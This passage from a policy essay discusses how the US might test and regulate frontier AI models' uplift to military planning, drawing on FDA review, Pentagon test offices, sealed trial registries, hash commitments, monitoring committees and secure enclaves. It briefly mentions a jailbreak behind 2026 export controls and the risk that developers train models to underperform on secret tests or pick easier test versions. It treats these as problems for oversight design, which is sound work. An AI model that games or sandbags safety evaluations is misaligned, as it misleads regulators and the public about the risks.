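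Carpenter and Ezell disagree with the institute mainly about what should come first. They want regulators to learn from lighter rules before anyone builds an approval system, as happened with drugs. The 1906 drug law let the government remove products from the market but gave it no veto over new drugs. They concede that this approach is risky if the first serious lesson is a catastrophe. Because short exercises are cheap, a reasonable middle course for military uplift is that Congress could require the tests now and decide whether to add a veto after a few years of results.

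The AI Now Institute drew a narrower lesson from the FDA after it brought together experts on drugs, law and AI, including Khlaaf and West. Its memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, calls an FDA for AI a "blunt metaphor." The participants did not agree on everything, but the memo strongly emphasizes the information that the FDA forces companies to produce. It describes the drug industry before the FDA as largely opaque, like the AI industry today.

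According to the memo, FDA-style review suits a specific application better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. A reviewer could test whether a specific application, such as a planning tool for army officers, works. The uplift to strangers comes from the general model, so the memo's objection applies there. But the objection is weaker when a reviewer tests for one named harm, since that does not require a complete list.

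The memo also argues that AI companies should have to prove their products' benefits, as drug companies do. For military uses, tests of the benefits would also produce evidence about the hazard. If a trial showed that a model made officers better planners, a reviewer would have a first estimate of how much it might help others, though novices could gain more or less than officers. If the Pentagon had to share such results with a separate reviewer, the government would get useful uplift data for little extra money.

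### What the United States has in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for national security risks. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company and published results on biology, hacking and software development, but not on conventional military tasks.

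CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whose members share expertise and assess risks jointly. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for testing. The task force began in November 2024 with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several civilian departments, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. On paper, it is the nearest thing to a government reviewer of military uplift. But it does not appear to have published any tests of military uplift, and nothing in the announcement gives it the power to demand a model or block one.

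President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second route for government testing. It directs officials to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

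The order would not cover a model that was excellent at military planning but poor at hacking. Thirty days would be enough for a three-hour planning exercise with a few hundred people, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. The order also bars any reading that would create a mandatory license.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

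The government said it imposed the export controls because of concern about a jailbreak, which is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

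Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quoted. The company had agreed to additional safeguards. The commentary *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

The order seems to have affected other companies too. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a program is voluntary "in name only" when companies have just seen a rival punished. The center is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded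 that the administration had created a licensing system. The foundation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a model had to do to pass.

On September 29, in the most recent step, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026).

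The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline. An auditor could also find that a model worked exactly as intended and gave strangers substantial military help. Only four of the eight companies on the War Department's May list for classified networks signed the accord, and Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection did not.

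### Which FDA powers are missing

| What the FDA does | Nearest counterpart for AI models | What is missing for military uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews trial plans in advance | None known | A say over the comparison group, the endpoint and the margin |
| Receives data from all the trials in an application, including failures | Voluntary access to models for CAISI and under the June order | The developers' own uplift results |
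| Reanalyzes the company's data | Government testers can run their own tests | Any published test of conventional military tasks |
| Inspects clinics | Auditors whom the companies choose and hire | Inspectors who answer to the government |
| Refuses approval before sale | Export controls and requests to delay a release | A law and a threshold for military uplift |
| Tells the company why it refused, and publishes much of its review of approved drugs | None known | Reasons that a developer can answer and outsiders can check |

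A government reviewer could improve on the FDA's process by running tests itself. The FDA has to work with the company's data because repeating a late-stage trial would be too expensive, but a reviewer with access to a model could afford to run the relief-convoy exercise. It would then matter much less how the developer chose its comparison group or whether it left out a bad result. The reviewer would still want the developer's data, at least to help decide what to test.

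The veto is the most powerful existing tool, and officials have mostly improvised it. The government has not published the June order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers a 2018 export control law the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never for anything as broad as the June order. Other export rules restrict sales for military use in certain countries, but it is unclear whether any would cover a model that helps people plan convoys.

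There is a case for letting officials act this way in an emergency, since they may have to respond within hours, using information they can't publish without making the danger worse. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But when the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. Anthropic says it received less than that, and other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid the same problem.

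Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell a safety decision from a political one. Transformer's newsletter article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real reason for the order was Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. There is no public proof of that, and Commerce did lift the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon continued to exclude Anthropic. But the administration can't easily refute the suspicion without publishing its reasons. It also declined to publish the framework that it reportedly completed in August under the June order. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not even know which models the framework covered.

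A lasting veto would probably require an act of Congress. In a separate analysis of the June order, Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without a basis in existing law. A new law could also set a threshold for military uplift, require the reviewer to give reasons for its decisions, and give developers a right to appeal. Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills to restrict AI models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Center for American Progress calls both early attempts.

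### When the reviewer is also the customer

FDA reviewers do not buy the drugs they approve, but in the AI case some of the same officials are responsible for both buying a capability and controlling its risks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*), who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

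On the task force, Michael handles the government's relationship with AI developers and how they report incidents. Since August 2025 he has also been responsible for the Pentagon office that awarded the four AI contracts of July 2025 and was a founding member of TRAINS. In October he said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion and that the government could use export controls to keep AI companies in line. A developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would have good reason to hesitate before reporting an incident to him, even if he holds both views honestly.

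The NSA has a similar double role. It is part of the Pentagon and spies on foreign networks, and under the June order its director decides which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as covered. If the government handled military uplift the same way, the Pentagon would judge how dangerous its own suppliers' products were.

A military reviewer would not necessarily be lenient. Armies strongly want to keep useful capabilities from their enemies, and they understand military tasks better than a civilian agency would. A general who knew that a model could plan a campaign would probably want to keep it off the open internet. In decisions about releasing such a model, the Pentagon's interests may be closer to the public's than the developer's are.

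But the Pentagon also wants AI models to have military skills. A June 2026 memorandum directs national security agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A reviewer inside the department would find it awkward to recommend that a developer remove those skills from a model. Developers also use revenue from ordinary customers to fund the models they sell to the government, so blocking a public release could weaken a supplier the Pentagon depends on. The department could also be too strict, by restricting a rival's model or punishing a company that refused its terms, so nobody can correct for this conflict of interest by assuming it always biases decisions in the same direction.

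In medicine, one agency approves a drug and another decides whether to pay for it, so the government's role as a buyer can provide a second check. The FDA approved aducanumab, and Medicare then restricted coverage of it. The AI Now memo describes doctors and insurers, who can refuse a drug, as a second line of defense. If a single department both reviewed and bought military AI, there would be no separate check by the buyer.

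Congress has dealt with this problem for military medicine. In 2017 the Pentagon was frustrated that the FDA had not approved freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry onto a battlefield more easily than frozen plasma. Lawmakers considered letting the Pentagon itself authorize medical products for troops. After objections, they passed a compromise that let the Pentagon ask for a faster review but left the decision to the FDA. The Pentagon got a quicker decision on the plasma, which the FDA authorized for military use in July 2018.

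Nuclear power is another precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety until critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both jobs properly. A 1974 law abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon, which is a good start, but Commerce also promotes American industry and wants US companies to lead in AI. CAISI relies on the companies to give it access to their models and on military agencies for much of the relevant expertise. Congress could let the Pentagon lend experts and design tasks, but leave the final judgment to an agency that neither buys models nor promotes their sale.

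### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon already has a test office that is independent of the officials who buy its weapons. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because members worried that those officials had too much control over testing the weapons they bought. The director's office oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions.

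Federal law protects the office. Under section 139 of Title 10, the president appoints a civilian director, whom the Senate must confirm. The director is independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons, can advise the secretary without anyone else's approval, and reports to Congress every year. For major programs, the armed services can't begin an operational test until the director approves the plan in writing. Employees of the company that made the weapon can't help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. Before full-scale production begins, the director must tell the secretary and Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon worked.

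Several of these rules would suit a reviewer of military uplift. Requiring advance approval of the test plan would stop a developer from picking a weak test. The rule about the maker's employees is stricter than anything in drug trials. Reports to Congress would make it harder for a secretary to hide an unfavorable result, even if part of the report had to be classified.

However, DOT&E has no veto, so the Pentagon can buy a weapon even if the office reports that it performs badly. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters to American and allied forces by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full-scale production after long delays in testing. The office also assesses whether a system helps American troops, and has no duty to assess how it could help anyone else. And the strictest rules apply to programs much larger than the AI agreements, which are worth up to $200 million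 each.

The office was also easy to shrink. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and argued that the cuts would get weapons to troops faster and save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, since the armed services have their own test organizations. But those organizations belong to the services that want the weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the cuts would damage oversight.

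Another Pentagon office, given the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI in 2022, is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's audit agency found the office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The office that awarded the 2025 AI contracts has a new name and website. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts say it should share more information with the public, as it used to.

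The law protected the DOT&E director's access to the secretary and Congress, but it did not stop the secretary from removing half of the office's staff. If Congress put a reviewer of military uplift inside the Pentagon, it would have to guarantee the reviewer's staff and budget in law as well. An agency outside the department would still depend on the president and Congress for money, but the official who wanted to buy the model could not cut the staff testing it.

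## Could registration and monitoring committees work for tests that must stay secret?

Even a well-protected government reviewer would have to do part of its work in secret. A drug company can publish the protocol for a blood pressure trial because nobody can do much harm with it. A military uplift test needs realistic tasks, and it produces hundreds of plans that graders sort from worst to best. Publishing the tasks or the ranked plans could teach attackers what works. But if everything stays secret, the public has to take the developer's or the government's word that the test was fair.

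### What has to stay secret

Most of the information a reader needs to judge a test is harmless to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer tested 900 people, gave half of them only web search, set a margin of 10 points and promised a result by the end of April. The tasks, the answers, the volunteers' conversations with the model and any methods for getting around its refusals do need protection.

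Amazon's trial supports this. Gupta and colleagues studied planning for acts far more dangerous than driving convoys, yet they published their eligibility rules, trial groups, grading scales and criteria for declaring uplift without revealing how to carry out an attack.

The result is harder to disclose safely, because attackers could use a finding of strong uplift to choose which model to use or steal. A registry could delay every result equally, or publish only whether each test passed and keep the size of the effect sealed. The second option seems better. Publishing only the reassuring results wouldn't work, since readers would soon work out that a missing result was a bad one. If a developer releases a model that did not pass, the public has a strong claim to know, even though attackers learn it too.

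The tasks also have to stay secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to do badly on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to hide tests from the companies that take them. Test questions also leak into training data by accident. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. For military uplift, such a body would need staff with security clearances, which the government grants after background checks to let people read secret material. It could also hold the rest of the sealed protocol.

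### A registry entry for the relief convoys

Suppose a developer registers the relief-convoy exercise for a new model. The exercise is harmless, so the whole protocol could be public, but the right-hand column shows what the developer would seal if the task were sensitive.

| Item | Public entry | Sealed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Code name and date of the exact version, with refusals switched off | Settings and connected software |
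| Participants | 900 adults with no logistics training, 450 per group, whom the custodian assigns by chance | Where and how the developer recruits them |
| Comparison tools | Spreadsheet and web search, as in the developer's earlier tests | Any specialist websites |
| Task | Plan relief deliveries in three hours | Maps, quantities and road closures |
| Grading | Share of plans in which every delivery arrives on time, according to a simulation | The simulation's code |
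| Margin | 10 percentage points | Nothing |
| Analysis | 95% interval for the difference between groups, counting everyone assigned; the model passes if the upper end is below +10 | Code, and rules for unfinished plans |
| Dates | Sessions March 1 to 26, 2027; one interim analysis halfway; result due April 30 | Nothing |

A model that adds nothing has about a 90% chance of passing if about 30% of people succeed without it. Now suppose 135 of 450 people (30%) succeed without the model and 162 of 450 (36%) succeed with it. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +12.1 points, so a developer that had not registered a margin could announce that it had found no significant uplift. With this entry online, anyone who saw the figures would know that the model had not passed, and the custodian could say so if the figures stayed sealed.

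The due date is a calendar date so that a developer cannot postpone its result by leaving the test unfinished. A developer could do so if the deadline ran from the end of data collection, as it does for US drug trials. The code name is there because a developer may not want competitors to know that a new model is coming. The registry could add the model's real name on the day it is released.

Not everyone thinks an uplift study should have a pass mark. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies. It favors detailed descriptions of how people use the model, and notes that nobody currently uses the results for a yes-or-no decision. A single number does hide a lot, and a test can collect descriptions too. But releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, and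 a developer that registers no threshold can decide afterward what the descriptions mean. The paper's experience is a better argument for running a small pilot before registering the full test than for dropping the threshold.

### How a hash seals the protocol

The sealed column needs a date that nobody can fake. A cryptographic commitment is the tool for this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes it as a way to commit to a message without revealing it. Whoever makes the commitment can reveal the message later but can't substitute a different one.

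One way to make a commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that produces the same string as the first. A registry could use it like this:

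1. The developer writes the sealed protocol and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It computes the hash, publishes it in the registry entry, and gives the file to the custodian.
3. The custodian hashes the file and confirms that the two strings match.
4. After the test, an auditor hashes the custodian's file again. If the string still matches, nobody has changed the protocol since the entry appeared.

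The random number prevents guessing. Suppose outsiders know the developer's standard form, and only 50,000 combinations of the missing details are plausible. Without the random number, a laptop could hash all of them in about a second and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take roughly 10¹⁹ years.

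*Improving data transparency in clinical trials using blockchain smart contracts* (Nugent, Upton and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which researchers hashed a drug trial's protocol and recorded the hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, which gave it a date. The existence of a trial's data then "becomes provable while the data remain confidential," according to *Blockchain technology for improving clinical research quality*. A registry could also date hashes without a cryptocurrency by sending each day's new ones to a few universities and newspapers.

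Nugent's group built a larger system that would record a whole trial this way. Their claim that it "prevents all forms of manipulation" is too strong, because they tested it on made-up data and a ledger will preserve a false measurement if someone enters one.

A hash proves only that a protocol existed by a certain date, so a developer could still run the test, look at the result and then write the protocol. The custodian can prevent this by withholding the tasks and random assignments until the entry is public. A developer could also seal five protocols with different analyses and later open the one that gave the most favorable result. The custodian therefore has to accept only one protocol per test, and the registry has to list every entry, including abandoned ones.

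The hash is useful even if a trusted custodian holds the text, because the custodian could be a government agency with its own interest in the outcome. The hash would let a later investigator detect whether the agency or the developer had swapped the file, and publishing it takes almost no effort. A cautious registry would publish two hashes from functions of different design, in case somebody breaks one of them.

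### Who has proposed registering AI tests?

Carro, Burnell and colleagues make the most direct proposal in *PREP-Eval*. They divide an evaluation into six phases and put registration at the end of the third, once the evaluators have settled the goals, the design and the plan. The registration can be public or private, or a secure third party can hold it. Evaluators may depart from the plan if they explain why in a final report, which they also register. Carro's group also mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, says it registers its plans in advance to speed up its work.

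This would suit a sealed protocol well, but nobody has set up a repository for it. Carro and colleagues also say that their procedure is poorly suited to very short timelines and that uplift studies may need a different procedure.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers uplift studies and describes four levels of openness. At the third, an independent party confirms that the registration was complete and dated before anyone collected data. The custodian could do this without publishing any of the protocol. According to the paper, however, registration does little against selective reporting if the outcome stays hidden. That is the main reason to publish at least whether the model passed.

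But they also recommend that researchers require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before making a new claim about AI's effects. In a test for harm, this could backfire, as Amazon's strict criteria could. If the model really raised the success rate in the convoy test from 30% to 40%, the test would detect the uplift about 89% of the time at the usual threshold and only about 64% at the stricter one. If the developer instead had to show that any uplift was below a margin of 10 percentage points, the stricter threshold would make that harder, because the wider confidence interval would have to fit below +10.

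### What developers' reports leave out

Other researchers have focused on what developers should report after a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting automated tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. According to Gupta's group, no developer's report had met this standard.

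Under one criterion, a developer must state the conditions that would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk, meaning which test results would have done so. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered these conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, a fictional developer sends its conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing.

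STREAM also allows a developer to leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms in the report what it saw. The custodian of a military uplift test could likewise publish a statement confirming only that the developer had followed the sealed protocol, that the registered analysis gave the reported result, and that no other registered test of the model was overdue.

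The standard measures only how fully a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can get full marks. Its first version also excludes uplift trials, although an appendix discusses them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven. One of the seven was stating which results would have changed the conclusion, so even these reports gave readers no clear way to tell whether a developer had moved its threshold.

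They also found an example of a test's form affecting its result. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a set of virology questions with one correct choice each, and both scored 59%. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation because it hadn't been published yet, but a developer that wanted to show no progress could deliberately choose the easier version. The public entry should therefore state how the test is graded, even if the questions stay sealed.

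Three reports from early 2025 are a small and dated sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. But a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is still discouraging. It collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test.

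Some of those gaps may exist because the database relies on contributed records. Most of the tests measure ordinary skills such as mathematics and programming, so secrecy can't explain much of what is missing. Developers leave out a lot that would be safe to publish, and a compulsory public entry would add information even if nobody opened the sealed part.

### Tests that never happen, and models that change

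The main problem with conventional military uplift is currently that developers don't test for it, and a registry of tests doesn't fix that. Readers can notice a missing entry only if they know there should be one. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that national governments keep a database of the most advanced models, and that developers have to report each qualifying model before public release. If such a database had a column for military uplift, anyone could see which models had no registered test. But both the listing and the test would have to be compulsory, since a developer that skips a voluntary test is unlikely to join a voluntary list that would reveal it.

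Speed is a more practical objection. Writing, reviewing and registering a protocol can take months, and by then the developer may have a newer model. But most of the convoy entry would stay the same from one model to the next, so a developer could register a standing protocol once, covering the comparison tools, grading, margin and analysis. For each new model, it would add a short entry with the version and dates, and the custodian would supply a fresh map. Using a standing protocol would also keep the comparison group's baseline from rising with each new model.

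A model can also change during the test. Under the randomized-trial guidelines, researchers should pin the version so that every volunteer uses the same model. Developers also need a rule for when to repeat the test if the model changes afterward. One option is to have the model plan a few hundred convoys by itself before the human trial and after every later update. If its score rose by more than a registered amount, the developer would have to repeat the human trial. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a model's own score may be a poor guide to how much it helps people, but this rule would still be better than letting the developer decide case by case.

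### Is there anything for a committee to monitor?

The usual reasons for a data monitoring committee are weak here. Patients in a drug trial can die while researchers wait for the final result, but the worst that is likely to happen to a volunteer in the convoy test is a dull afternoon. Many uplift tests are also over in a day. Even when early results show strong uplift, there is often no reason to stop, because the remaining sessions harm nobody and make the estimate more precise. (Sensitive tasks are different, since each extra session produces more material to guard and may teach another volunteer something dangerous.)

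The simulation should send its scores straight to the custodian, because a developer that sees the results as they arrive can recruit weaker volunteers for the second half, or stop on a day when the confidence interval happens to fall below the margin. *Data Validation and Verification Using Blockchain in a Clinical Trial* describes a breast cancer trial in which patients entered their data in a phone app, which hashed each new entry together with the previous hash and a secret key. The app released the key only when the patient had finished. Because each hash depended on the one before, nobody could delete or alter an entry in the middle without detection. An uplift test could chain its scores in the same way to reveal later changes.

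The other remaining job is independent analysis, which has to start before the first session. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that the special role of independent evaluators is to judge whether a test's design is good enough to support the claim the developer wants to make. A hash can't show this. If the sealed task is too hard for anyone to finish, the model will pass however useful it is, and only someone who has read the task will know why.

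The committee would read the sealed protocol and approve or reject it before the registry entry goes online. At the end, a statistician who works for the committee would run the registered analysis. The committee wouldn't need to do anything else for a test that takes an afternoon.

The convoy test lasts four weeks, so an interim analysis is possible after 225 people in each group. If 68 people (30%) have succeeded without the model and 113 (50%) with it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 29 points, entirely above the margin. The committee should have to report such a result at once, even though the test continues, because the developer may already have given the model to its own staff, early customers or a military, and may be preparing a public release. If the true uplift were exactly 10 points, analysing the results both halfway and at the end would trigger such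 a report by chance in about 4% of tests, which is tolerable when the immediate consequence is a letter.

### Who would serve, and who would pay

The chair of the Vioxx committee took a consulting contract from Merck. The simplest protection against such ties is to keep the developer out of appointments. An agency that neither buys AI models nor promotes their sale could choose members for fixed terms and assign them to tests by lot. A developer could object to a member who had worked for a competitor but could not pick the replacement.

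Developers could still pay, through a set fee to the agency when they register a test, whatever the result. This would work much like the FDA's application fees. The agency would pay committee members the same daily rate whether the model passed or not. Members should also agree not to work for any developer, or for a military office that buys AI, for perhaps two years afterward.

The hardest part of setting up a monitoring committee is finding independent members. Many people with a clearance and knowledge of military planning got both from the armed forces or a contractor, and experts without such ties often have no clearance. But not every member needs a clearance. A statistician can compare two groups' scores without knowing what the task was, though whoever judges whether the task is realistic does need to see it.

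Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year, and each model has one test, with a committee of five that includes two members with security clearances. The 32 tests would have 64 seats for cleared members, which eight people could fill if each served on eight tests a year. It should be possible to find eight retired officers and laboratory scientists with no current ties to the industry or the Pentagon, though they might all share the habits of the institutions that trained them.

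### What members would need to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and the developer tells them little about it. At the middle level, they get a partial view of the model's inner workings and substantial information about its training, safeguards and earlier tests. At the highest level, they can see everything and retrain the model. The paper suggests that the highest level may be suitable when a decision to deploy depends on the result.

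A military uplift test that could block a release would call for extensive access to the model, but the monitoring committee itself wouldn't need that much. It would be checking a trial with human volunteers, so information about the testing would matter more than access to the model's inner workings. Members would need the developer's own test results for the same skill and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They should also be able to read a sample of the volunteers' conversations, to see whether people used the model seriously or gave up after two questions. The testers, not the committee, should retrain the model to find out whether someone who stole it could easily make it better at planning.

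Members would also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A committee can't read a protocol, ask for changes and wait for 900 volunteers in a week, so the developer would have to register the test well before it planned to release the model.

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or carry ideas to a competitor, especially if the same people review several companies. Charnock's group thinks that ordinary precautions from other industries would mostly deal with this, such as background checks, reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, and logs of every file a visitor opens. These would probably protect a developer's documents well enough. But committee members would still remember what a rival's model could do,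 so they would also need to sign confidentiality agreements.

It is harder to show that the developer supplied the right model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a technical solution called a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts its memory so even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, both sides check a signed hash of the software inside. The developer then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. The enclave releases only the overall scores and then shuts down.

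The team ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from MLCommons, an industry group that designs AI tests, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. A trial two years earlier had handled only GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. That is real progress, but the protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud company work together against a user. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and half of the paper's authors work there, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers for protection. A military uplift test should run on computers that the model's developer doesn't own.

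The pilot also used prepared questions, whereas in the convoy test 450 people would each type into the enclave for three hours without the developer seeing any of it. Nothing in the design seems to rule this out, but the pilot did not try it. An enclave only proves which model was inside, so the custodian would still have to check that the developer later released the same model, apart from the added safeguards.

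### If the developer ignores the committee

A drug company can reject its committee's advice, and an AI developer could do the same. The auditors in the September accord don't change this, since the companies hire them. The charter for an uplift test should let the committee write to both public officials and the company, as AstraZeneca's vaccine committee could. The committee would send any report of strong uplift to the developer and the government reviewer on the same day, and the developer would have to answer in writing before releasing the model.

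In the United States today, the reviewer would have no clear legal power to act on such a letter. The committee should therefore have advance permission to publish one sentence if the developer goes ahead, saying that the developer released a model that did not pass its registered test. The sentence would not include any tasks, answers or scores. Some developers would still release the model, but they could no longer cite the committee as evidence that the model was safe.

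Committees also make mistakes, and publishing a wrong sentence could cost a developer a lot of money. Before publication, the developer should be able to ask for a second statistician, chosen by the agency, to rerun the analysis on the custodian's data. With 900 scores and a registered method, that should take a day or two.
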